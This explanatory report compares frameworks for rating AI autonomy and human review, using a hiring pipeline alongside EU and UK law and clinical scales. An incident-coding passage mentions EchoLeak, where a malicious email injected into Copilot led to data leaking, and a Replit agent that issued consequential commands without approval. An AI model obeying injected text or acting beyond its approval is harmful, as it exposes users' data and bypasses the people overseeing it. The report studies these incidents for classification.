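The levels of technical autonomy do not cover every system, because the four yes-or-no questions allow 16 combinations of answers and only five have a level. Suppose the summariser can search the web for information about an applicant but does not learn from the summaries it writes. The answer is then "yes" for outside data and "no" for learning, and no level matches that combination. Simmler and Frischknecht accept that the yes-or-no answers are a simplification. Reporting the four answers separately would avoid the gap.

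### Separate scores for watching and stepping in

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions. Two concern its design (how little of its behaviour people specified in advance, and how well it adapts to change). Two cover the range and complexity of its tasks, and two cover the variety and changeability of its surroundings. The last two are independence from human intervention and independence from human oversight. The ratings form a chart with eight axes and six levels on each, which allows 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different patterns.

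The two independence scores matter most for classifying human review. This table paraphrases their levels:

| Level | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Needs people to intervene continuously | Needs continuous monitoring |
| 1 | Needs frequent intervention, or only informs a person's decision | Needs regular checks while it runs |
| 2 | Needs occasional intervention to work at its best, or directs a person's decision | Needs checks in exceptional cases, usually when it asks for them |
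| 3 | Needs minimal intervention, and only in extended operation | Needs a check at the end of each mission |
| 4 | Needs only occasional intervention, even in extended operation | Needs regular audits afterwards |
| 5 | Needs no intervention in any intended setting | Gets an audit only after an accident or incident |

Porter and colleagues separate intervention from monitoring because a system that needs little intervention may still need frequent monitoring, for instance to comply with the law. They criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agent profiles for combining the two in one autonomy rating.

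The automatic rejections score 5 for independence from intervention. If a manager reviews the previous month's emails each month, the rejections score 4 for independence from oversight. If the company instead reviews emails only when an applicant complains, the oversight score rises to 5 and the intervention score stays the same.

Now suppose the company holds each rejection for a day and expects the recruiter to check the queue, although she seldom needs to cancel anything. Independence from intervention is then about 4, and independence from oversight falls to about 1. A single autonomy level would hide this difference. But INSYTE rates a system based on how its designers intend people to use it, so the scores would be the same even if the recruiter never opened the queue. Porter and colleagues suggest comparing intended use with actual use once the system is running.

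Sixteen researchers and practitioners tested the framework on systems such as robotaxis and medical triage tools. In the first round, four of the seven participants found the process easy, quite easy or manageable with some effort. After revisions, all nine participants in the second round gave one of these ratings. One of the nine was still unsure where the system ended, and asked whether the user of a clinical decision-support tool was part of it.

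Porter and colleagues say that drawing the system's boundary takes judgement. They suggest choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels when in doubt, to avoid underestimating the risk, but this rule does not determine where the boundary lies. If the hiring company counts the recruiter as a user, the summariser is a tool that only informs her, but if it counts her as part of the system, the system produces the shortlist without outside help.

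### Authority to change the system

All these ratings concern how a system handles its cases. Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, instead defines autonomy by who may change the system itself. Tan distinguishes *occupancy* (making a decision) from *revision authority* (being allowed to change how the system makes it). Under this definition, a learned model that makes millions of decisions has no autonomy if it lacks the authority to alter its own settings or code, even if people rarely look at its output.

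Tan grades systems by the highest level of their design that an AI can change by itself. The grades run downwards, from S3 to S1:

- *S3, self-tuning*: the AI adjusts settings within code that already exists. In hiring, it might move the cut-off score when more people apply.
- *S2, self-rewriting*: the AI writes new code that fits the existing design. It might replace the scoring program with another that takes in the same records and still produces a score.
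- *S1, self-architecting*: the AI changes the design. It might remove the scoring stage and add a written test. Tan regards this grade as an aspiration.

Each grade has a weak form, in which a person or a schedule starts the revision, and a strong form, in which the AI also works out when a revision is needed. An agent that rewrites the scorer on request is a weak S2, and a strong S2 if it also detects that the old scorer has stopped working well. Tan requires every rewrite at this grade to pass a verification procedure, with a tested non-AI version kept as a fallback. The developer has to prove the grade with records, such as the code change, the test results and the evidence that triggered the rewrite. This is stricter than the self-ratings in *ZGCM-1*.

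At every grade in Tan's definition, people decide what the system is for. Under ISO/IEC's definition, by contrast, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use. Tan also grades the system together with the process that maintains it. For example, a self-driving car may run fixed software while the company's fleet programme collects data, develops new software and sends out updates. Tan would assign the grade to the car and the programme together.

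Revision authority cannot replace a rating of human review. The hiring software rejects 800 people without review, yet it has no revision authority if its code and settings are fixed. A scorer that rewrote itself would have a lot of revision authority even if a recruiter approved every rejection. But revision authority is worth rating as well, because if the software has rewritten its scorer since last month, an audit of last month's rejections is little guide to this month's.

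### Combining the ratings

Suppose the company now sends the recruiter a daily list of the rejections already sent. On Simmler and Frischknecht's automation axis, parsing and scoring are at Level 5. Sorting is at Level 4, because the software acts and then informs her. Shortlisting is at Level 1, because she decides. A regulator wants one level for these four stages.

The simplest rules are the maximum, the minimum and the mean. A weighted mean gives some stages more influence than others:

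$$\bar{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $L_i$ is the level of stage $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight for how much its consequences matter. Parasuraman and colleagues' concern with the consequences of bad decisions is a reason to include weights, but someone has to choose them. One option is to weight each stage by the number of applicants who pass through it, which is 1,000 for each of the first three stages and 200 for shortlisting. A company that worries mostly about hiring the wrong person might instead give shortlisting seven times the weight of each earlier stage.

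| Rule | Calculation | Result | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Highest of 5, 5, 4, 1 | 5 | One unsupervised stage can do the harm, whatever people do elsewhere |
| Minimum | Lowest of 5, 5, 4, 1 | 1 | Every case reaches the person, who can undo earlier mistakes |
| Mean | 15 ÷ 4 | 3.75 | All stages matter equally, and all steps between levels are the same size |
| Mean weighted by applicants | 14,200 ÷ 3,200 | 4.44 | A stage matters in proportion to the number of people it handles |
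| Mean weighted towards shortlisting | 21 ÷ 10 | 2.1 | Hiring the wrong person matters far more than wrongly rejecting someone |

All five rows describe the same system, so a company that wants to appear closely supervised can report 1, and a critic can report 5.

A late human stage can lower a pipeline's minimum and mean autonomy levels even when the earlier stages remain just as automated. Without shortlisting, the levels are 5, 5 and 4, with a minimum of 4 and a mean of 4.67. Adding the recruiter's shortlisting stage lowers the minimum to 1 and the mean to 3.75, although nothing changes for the 800 applicants she never sees. The maximum avoids this problem but can fail to reflect human oversight. It would stay at 5 even if every rejection needed her approval, because the parser would still run unsupervised.

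The mean also depends on how finely someone divides the pipeline. If an engineer counts parsing as three Level 5 stages instead of one, the mean rises from 3.75 to 4.17, even though the software is the same.

Another problem with any mean is that the levels establish an order but do not establish that the steps between them are equal. *ZGCM-1* gives the same warning about its own averages. For example, a pipeline with all four stages at Level 4 has a higher mean than the hiring pipeline, 4 against 3.75. But if going from Level 4 to Level 5 is as big a change as three ordinary steps, Level 5 counts as 7. The hiring pipeline's mean then rises to 4.75 while the other's stays at 4, which reverses their order. The maximum and minimum avoid this problem because they use only the order of the levels.

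The minimum is more useful if the company calculates it for each applicant's route instead of the whole pipeline. The 800 rejected applicants pass through stages rated 5, 5 and 4, so their minimum is 4. The other 200 also reach the recruiter, whose stage is rated 1, so their minimum is 1. Reporting "Level 4 for 800 applicants and Level 1 for 200" shows the automatic rejections that a single rating of 1 would leave out. The Level 1 rating assumes that the recruiter can undo earlier mistakes, which is reasonable as long as she reads the original applications. If she saw only the summaries, Level 1 would be too low for those 200 applicants.

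## Deciding which output is the final one

A label such as "human-reviewed" describes a pipeline's final output, so someone has to decide which output that is. At the hiring company, it could be the 800 rejection emails the software sends, the 200 summaries the AI model writes or the five job offers the interviewers make. Depending on the choice, people review all of the final outputs, a fifth of them or none.

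### Five rules

There are at least five ways to choose, and people who use one often don't say so:

- *The model's last output*: the last thing the AI produces.
- *The last output before a person sees it*: whatever the software hands over to a human.
- *The first act that takes effect on someone*: the first step that changes a person's situation, such as a refusal or a payment.
- *The first act that nobody can undo*: the point after which a correction comes too late.
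- *The output that settles the result in practice*: possibly an early score or ranking, even if someone else formally decides later.

The table applies each rule to the hiring pipeline.

| Rule | Final output | Outputs that people review |
|---|---|---|
| Model's last output | The 200 summaries | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Last output before a person sees it | The 200 applications passed on, with their summaries | 200 of 200 (100%) |
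| First act that takes effect | 800 rejection emails and the recruiter's 200 decisions | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| First act that nobody can undo | The five hires, if the company can reopen any rejection until then | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Output that settles the result | 800 scores below the cut-off, and people's decisions on the other 200 applicants | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The first rule depends on what counts as the model. If the company counts only the language model, the last outputs are the summaries. If it counts all its software, the last output is a rejection email for 800 applicants and a summary for the other 200, so coverage drops to 20%.

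The second rule gives 100% for almost any pipeline, because it selects outputs by whether a person sees them. It leaves out the 800 rejected applicants. The rule is still useful for finding where people first become involved, but it cannot measure how much they review.

The fourth rule depends on when a rejection becomes permanent. The company might say that it can reopen any application until it has filled the last post. An applicant who accepts a worse job the day after the rejection email would say that the rejection became permanent much earlier, with the email, which nobody reviewed.

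The third and fifth rules both give 20% here, but they can give different figures. Suppose the software lists the 200 remaining applications in order of score, and the recruiter nearly always invites the first 20. Her decision is still the first act that takes effect on each of the 200, so the third rule still gives 20%. Under the fifth rule, the scores now determine 980 of the 1,000 results and the interviewers decide only the other 20, so coverage falls to 2%.

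### Three coverage figures for one process

Most disagreements about review coverage are about which outputs to count in the denominator. Suppose software rejects 800 of 1,000 applicants, and people review the other 200 and hire 5. People then review 100% of hires, 20% of applicants and 0% of automatic rejections. All three figures are correct, but the first is nearly uninformative because people run the last stage, so it is always 100%. If the company raised the cut-off and the software rejected 950 applicants, people would still review 100% of hires but only 5% of applicants.

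Descriptions of a pipeline tend to omit cases that software filters out early, partly because each later stage counts only the cases that reach it. The recruiter records a decision on all 200 applications she receives, so her records show complete human review. The interviewers' records show the same for 20 people.

Mistakes in the early stages are also harder to notice. A manager will probably find out within months if the company hires someone unsuitable, but if the software rejects someone excellent, the company has no performance record to compare with the score. If the company checks its scorer against the careers of the people it hired, it covers only five of the 1,000 applicants, all of whom the scorer had rated highly. Rejected applicants are poorly placed to complain, since the rejection email may look the same whether a person or a program made the decision.

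### The SCHUFA case

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to choose between two boundaries in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), a dispute about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. According to the judgment, a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its contractual partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

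This argument mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the bank's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA had not made one, and the article did not apply to it. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be a decision.

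The CJEU worked through three conditions:

1. *There must be a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, but one of its recitals gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human ..." as examples. The court read the concept broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. *The decision must rest solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, so the score met this condition.
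3. *It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.* The Wiesbaden court had found that banks draw "strongly" on the score, and that a low one leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that the score significantly affects the applicant.

The score was therefore a decision in its own right whenever it "plays a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. This applies the fifth rule by drawing the boundary around the output that determines the result in practice. A bank employee may well have signed the refusal, but SCHUFA's score was still automated. The bank's use of the score mattered only to the third condition.

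The court supported this reading by describing what would follow from SCHUFA's interpretation. People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not have made a decision, so it would owe OQ no explanation. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, since it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Splitting the work between two companies would therefore have left her without an explanation. The ruling means that this kind of scoring is unlawful unless it falls under an Article 22 exception for contractual necessity, authorisation by law or explicit consent.

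The 800 automatic rejections would count as decisions even without this ruling, because the recital mentions recruitment directly. The ruling matters if the hiring company buys its scores from a supplier, because a supplier whose scores determine who gets rejected can no longer avoid Article 22 on the grounds that its client sends the emails.

The court set no percentage for how "strongly" a bank must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. A score that leads to refusal in almost all cases qualifies, but the court did not say whether it still would if the bank overrode one low score in five. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the same score can be a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion and not a decision when another treats it as one factor among several. The credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it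 processes their data, when it may not know how a bank, employer or insurer will use the score. One solution the article considers is to treat all credit agency scores as decisions, whoever buys them.

Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, read the judgment more narrowly in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, arguing that it covers only scores that buyers weight heavily. They call the premise of the ruling "questionable" because, in their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders not to decide on the score alone. But the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings of fact about how banks behaved. If a bank signs such a contract and then refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the contract is weak evidence of who decided.

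### Article 22 since SCHUFA

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning within a single organisation later in December 2023. The public employment service had developed software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and its advisers used the estimates when assigning people to different kinds of support. The court held that an estimate could be an automated decision if it largely determined which support a jobseeker was assigned, even though an adviser formally made that choice. On this reading, the hiring company could not avoid Article 22 by building its own scorer and placing a recruiter after it.

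In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the CJEU ruled in February 2025 on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling gives people more reason to show that a score is a decision, but it does not clarify how heavily a buyer must rely on the score for it to count as one.

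Article 22 has not changed, although the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White noted in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

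### "Preparatory" tasks in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches preparatory work from the opposite direction. It lists certain uses as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and places extra duties on the companies that provide it. Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify in four ways:

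- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The CJEU refused to treat SCHUFA's score as merely a preparatory act, whereas the AI Act can exempt a system because its task is preparatory. The two conflict less than they seem to, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act. Profiling means automatically evaluating things such as a person's reliability or performance at work. SCHUFA's scores are profiling, and so are the hiring company's. The company's scorer therefore cannot be exempt as preparatory, however many people work on the applications afterwards.

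The parser is a harder case. The Act lists turning unstructured documents into structured records as an example of a narrow procedural task, so a supplier selling the parser by itself would have a good argument for exemption. But if the parser misreads the dates on someone's CV, the scorer will reject that person just as if the scorer had made the mistake. The exemption suits a parser whose mistakes a person would catch, but in this pipeline nobody sees them for four applicants in five.

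Providers first judge for themselves whether a listed system is exempt, and a provider that considers its system exempt must document why before selling it. EU governments gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission's original proposal for the amendments did not change the four grounds for exemption.

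### Drawing the line at a particular act

Another way to set the boundary is to specify which action is being rated. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) does this for clinical software by assigning a level to each *task-action pair*, which is one thing the software does for one purpose within a particular workflow. The same product can therefore have several levels, and evaluators don't need to pick a final output for the whole product.

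The main question is whether the software has *execution authority*, meaning permission to make an act take effect, and whether a person must authorise each act. The table lists the five levels with an analogy from hiring for each.

| Level | Name | Equivalent in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Summarises an application |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends rejecting it |
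| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares a rejection that goes out when the recruiter approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends rejections by itself below a fixed cut-off |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the screening over many months and adjusts how it does so |

Software moves from A1 to A2 when it starts to prepare an order that a computer could carry out. A clinician still decides in both cases, but has less left to do at A2. At A1, a clinician who reads a suggestion to change a dose has to write the prescription, while at A2 the clinician receives a completed prescription and only has to release it. Liu and Liu require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

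At A3, the software can act without anyone authorising the particular case at the time. Approving the general arrangement in advance, as the hiring company did when it set its cut-off, is not enough for A2. A one-day delay in which the recruiter could veto each email would not be enough either, because the email would still go out if she did nothing. A3 therefore includes some systems that the OECD would call human-on-the-loop and others that it would call human-out-of-the-loop.

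*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* similarly places its critical transition at Level 3, where software moves from advising to carrying out delegated tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also distinguishes drafting orders for a clinician's approval from placing an order autonomously. It adds a consideration from the fourth rule, arguing that human oversight is most meaningful before irreversible or consequential acts, and less so as a nominal final check.

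Liu and Liu present their scale as a viewpoint and call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same levels. One likely source of disagreement is the list of pairs. If a hospital lists "summarise the referral" but not "put the referral in the routine queue", the second action gets no level, even though it may make a patient wait months.

### Autonomous readings and autonomous weapons

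The American Medical Association draws the boundary much earlier. The taxonomy in its billing codes divides medical AI into three categories. *Assistive* software detects relevant data, *augmentative* software analyses or measures the data, and *autonomous* software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time. The autonomous category has three levels. At the first, the software offers a diagnosis or management options, but a physician must act to implement them. At the second, it starts the process itself and gives the physician an opportunity to override it. At the third, it starts managing the condition, and the physician has to take the initiative to contest it.

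Suppose a program examines a photograph of a patient's retina, reports signs of diabetic eye disease, and recommends referral to a specialist. Under the AMA's taxonomy, the program is autonomous even if nothing happens until a doctor makes the referral. On Liu and Liu's scale, it would probably be A1, because it only advises. The program and the doctor have the same roles under both schemes, but the classifications differ because the schemes treat different outputs as final.

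The AMA's choice makes sense for billing, which depends on who interpreted the image. But a patient can't learn much from the word "autonomous" about whether a doctor will see the result before it affects her care. The hiring summaries would cause the same confusion. The AI writes each one without help, so it would count as autonomous under a scheme that classified the writing, but not under one that classified the rejection.

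The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may detect, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention and guide itself to the chosen one.

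This definition makes fairly clear which step to examine. Adding another stage of analysis before selection, or another report afterwards, doesn't change how the weapon is classified. However, the definition barely covers which options the operator receives. Software might discard 800 possible targets and show the operator 200, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous if the operator chose among those. This may be acceptable for a weapon, since the software does no harm to the targets it discards. A hiring rule modelled on the definition would have to name the harmful act, which is rejection. Software that can "select and reject" applicants without further human input would then be autonomous, and sending the 800 emails would meet the definition.

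### Working backwards from the harm

Researchers who study AI incidents have an advantage because they can start from what went wrong. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 from three public databases, mainly to find out whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI causes. They compared 1,901 of the incidents with the companies' financial filings from before and after, and found that half belonged to a type of risk the company had not disclosed at either point.

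They wrote rules for assigning each incident one of the OECD's four levels. The coder first identifies the system's act "through which the harm occurred", then asks who stood between that act and the people harmed. The levels keep roughly their usual meanings but describe that act rather than the whole system.

Two further instructions make it harder to count a human as in the loop. The person harmed never counts, and an organisation counts only if a person there reviews each case. An automatic threshold is classed as out of the loop, even if someone chose it in advance.

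If the software rejects a strong applicant because of a parsing error, the rejection is the harmful act and no person stood between the software and the applicant, so the level is out of the loop. If the recruiter rejects someone because a summary omitted a qualification, the level is in the loop or human support, depending on whether the coder treats the summary as an output the recruiter acted on or as a tool the recruiter used. One company can therefore have incidents at different levels, and a person at the end of the pipeline does not lower the autonomy level assigned to harm that bypassed that person.

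Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, labeled the incidents and had to support each label with a quotation from the records. On 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure combines several labels, and Allmendinger and colleagues don't report a separate one for autonomy. They also don't report how many incidents fell at each level, so their paper offers a way to classify incidents but no estimate of how often harm occurs with nobody in the loop.

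The AI Incident Database, one of their three sources, has used a different method. Its taxonomy has three levels, in which "the system" operates independently, operates under human observation, or makes suggestions that a person chooses to follow. For a pipeline, the coder again has to decide which part counts as "the system".

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) also classifies the event, using the authority that an AI agent exercised at the time rather than the maximum its product advertises. In the EchoLeak case, an attacker could exploit Microsoft's Copilot through a malicious email that the user never had to click. The registry codes Copilot as an "assistant" here because it retrieved the email during an interaction the user had started. It codes an agent from the coding company Replit as "semi-autonomous" because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for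 each, but within a task its user had delegated. A bot that continuously selected and published text without a human check is coded as "fully autonomous".

EchoLeak would probably get a very different label under Allmendinger and colleagues' rule. If Copilot leaked data before anyone could review or stop it, the act was out of the loop. Both methods start from the event, but the registry's label depends partly on who began the task, while Allmendinger and colleagues' label depends only on who could have prevented the harm. Their label would be more useful to someone whose data leaked.

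These choices affect any statistics that compare autonomy levels. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the share of incidents in which someone stopped the system rises with its autonomy, from 18% for non-agentic tools to 23% for decision aids and 32% for agents that carry out several steps with little supervision. Moving EchoLeak from the lowest group to the highest would change the percentages for both. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which sorted 695 incidents into low and high autonomy, warns that its counts describe publicly documented failures, not how common failures are in use.

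### Can a developer change the label?

Suppose the hiring company wants a better label without treating any applicant differently. How hard that is depends on the rule.

*The model's last output* is the easiest definition to manipulate. The company can add a language model just before any stage where a person reads something, and call that model's output final. It can also describe the scorer as ordinary software, so that the 1,000 scores no longer count as AI outputs.

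If the final output is defined as *the last output before a person sees it*, achieving complete review on paper takes even less work. One employee can read a few applications, and the review rate will be 100% because the unread cases are not counted.

Defining the final output as *the first act that takes effect* makes it harder for the company to move, because a rejected applicant has lost the chance of a job wherever the company draws its boundary. But the company could avoid formally rejecting anyone by not sending rejection emails and leaving the 800 applications "under consideration" forever. The rule therefore needs an addition, such as treating silence as a rejection once the company has filled the posts.

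Under the rule *the first act that nobody can undo*, the company could change which output is final by adding a line to each email saying that applicants may ask a person to reconsider. Every rejection would then count as reversible, and the final output would move to a later stage where people make the decisions. If three out of 800 applicants used the offer, the company would have gained a much better label by reviewing three more cases. A stricter version of the rule would count an act as reversible only if people actually reverse it when it is wrong.

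*The output that settles the result* is the rule least affected by redrawing the pipeline, because moving a line on a diagram does not change how often the recruiter follows the scores. The company can still make the evidence less clear. It could pass a few low-scoring applicants to her in each round, so that the cut-off no longer decides every case, or its supplier could add a contract term against relying on the score alone. Outsiders who have the records can still check how closely the results follow the scores, but without them they have to take the company's word. This need for records makes the rule the hardest to apply.

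The legal and clinical boundaries have weak points too. The AI Act's exemption depends on the provider's own description of what a system is intended to do. A company might avoid a definition based on a named act, such as rejecting applicants, by saying that its software only "deprioritises" them. Liu and Liu's levels require someone to list every action.

A company can also divide a pipeline among suppliers, with one selling the parser, another the scorer and a third the program that sends the emails. The first can say that it only converts documents, the second that it only supplies a number, and the third that it only sends what its client tells it to. Each statement is true, but together they describe a process in which no supplier's product rejects anyone. In SCHUFA, where the process was split between two companies, the CJEU looked at what happened to the loan applicant. Following one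 applicant from submission to result works equally well with three suppliers, because the number of companies doesn't change the route.

Allmendinger and colleagues' rule identifies the final output after the fact. An outsider picks the act, so the developer has little room to choose the boundary. But the rule can't be applied without an incident. The databases they used depend on media coverage, and an applicant whose CV the parser misread would have to discover the mistake before anyone could report it.

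## When human review counts, and how often it is needed

Once we choose the final output, we know where a person should check, but not whether the check can change anything. Suppose the hiring company has a recruiter review its 800 automatic rejections. She sees a list of names and scores and clicks "reject all". Review coverage of applicants rises from 20% to 100%, but every applicant gets the same result as before.

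### What a review needs

The label "human-reviewed" hides at least six separate facts about a check:

| Component | What to find out | How it could fail for the 800 rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of the outputs does a person examine? | The recruiter opens 50 of them |
| Timing | Does she examine them before they take effect? | She reads them after the emails have gone |
| Information | Can she see what would reveal a mistake? | She sees the score but not the application |
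| Competence | Does she know the job and the software's weaknesses? | Nobody has told her that the parser misreads dates |
| Time | How long does she have for each case? | She has two seconds |
| Authority | Can she overrule the software without suffering for it? | Her manager questions every override |

Strength in one component can't make up for the absence of another. A recruiter with full authority and an hour per case will still approve a wrong rejection if she sees only the score.

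*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) proves that if two runs of a system leave identical records but only one has gone wrong, anyone who reads only the record must give both the same verdict, so one verdict will be mistaken. Adding more checkers who read the same record doesn't help. The paper's example is a list of references, since a fake citation can look exactly like a real one until somebody searches for the cited work. It cites an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist.

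The same thing can happen in hiring. If the parser misreads a strong applicant's dates, the record may be identical to that of a weak applicant whose dates it read correctly. Even a committee of ten recruiters could not tell the two applicants apart without opening the original CVs.

A reviewer's authority depends partly on how the employer treats people who disagree with the software. The UK data protection regulator wrote that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The regulator also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have assessed its outputs. Frequent agreement alone is little evidence of carelessness, because a careful reviewer will agree about 98% of the time with software that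 is right 98% of the time. An employer could learn more by adding cases with known mistakes to a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

### The UK test

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the UK's version of the EU's data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

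The old article banned solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with a few exceptions. The new articles generally permit such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to review it. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

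The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator at the time, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, meaningful involvement requires a person who:

- reviews the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- is able to influence the outcome
- has the discretion and authority to alter the decision
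- has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person has to meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Helping to design the system is not enough either, because that happens long before anyone applies, so the hiring company's choice of cut-off score does not count as human review. The criteria cover five of the six components in the table above, but not how long a reviewer needs. The list is not exhaustive, so the regulator could still object to two seconds per case, though it would have to argue that nobody could consider the relevant data in that time.

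An appeal doesn't count as involvement either. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* says that human *involvement* happens while the organisation is making the decision and helps determine whether that decision is solely automated. Human *intervention* is a review that a person can request after a solely automated decision. If the company offers to reconsider any of its 800 rejections, it provides a safeguard, but the rejections remain solely automated.

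Some automatic rejections fall outside the test because the ICO doesn't regard them as decisions. Employers often begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, software that filters people on the answers only applies a fixed rule and doesn't evaluate anyone. The company's cut-off is also a fixed rule, but the software applies it to a score based on an evaluation of the applicant, so those rejections are decisions. A program that rejects every CV without the word "Python" is harder to classify. It looks like a fixed rule, but an applicant who wrote "Django developer" might reasonably feel evaluated.

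The wording of Article 22A is settled law, but the five criteria could still change because the guidance isn't final. The ICO planned to publish the finished version in winter 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Commission still described the guidance as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

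### Employers who thought they were reviewing

While consulting on the draft, the ICO also published *Recruitment rewired*, which sets out what it learned from more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. The report concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. Most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand.

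Evidence suggested that hiring managers looked mainly at the top of the dashboard. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager everyone's answers. She is trained to review all of them, but she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked to reject each candidate and had the authority and information to decide otherwise.

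So the legal category can differ between two candidates for the same job, because the successful one gets a real assessment while the rejected one gets a score that someone confirms with a click. The ICO wants employers either to apply meaningful human involvement to each candidate at each stage, or to accept that they are automating decisions and provide the required safeguards. Many employers had provided none of these safeguards because they didn't think the rules covered them, although many did have ordinary procedures for challenging a rejection.

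The hiring company could choose the second option. ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) tells applicants that an employer's system may reject them for a low score before a recruiter reviews the application, and that this can be lawful with safeguards. The company could then keep its 800 automatic rejections, but it would have to stop describing the process as human-reviewed.

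The findings are limited because employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them or report how many had human review that counted. Volunteers might be more careful than average, which would make the problem worse among other employers, but the report can't establish that.

Survey results are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research on organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The assessment also infers that many systems retain some human involvement, because many organisations call their systems "decision support". The recruitment findings cast doubt on that inference, because those employers used the same label and would presumably have told a survey that they check outputs.

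### The same test in the EU

The EU has kept the older rule, and guidelines from its data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*. A decision still falls under the rule if the reviewer approves every score. The SCHUFA judgment, discussed above, applies a similar idea to a bank that nearly always follows someone else's score.

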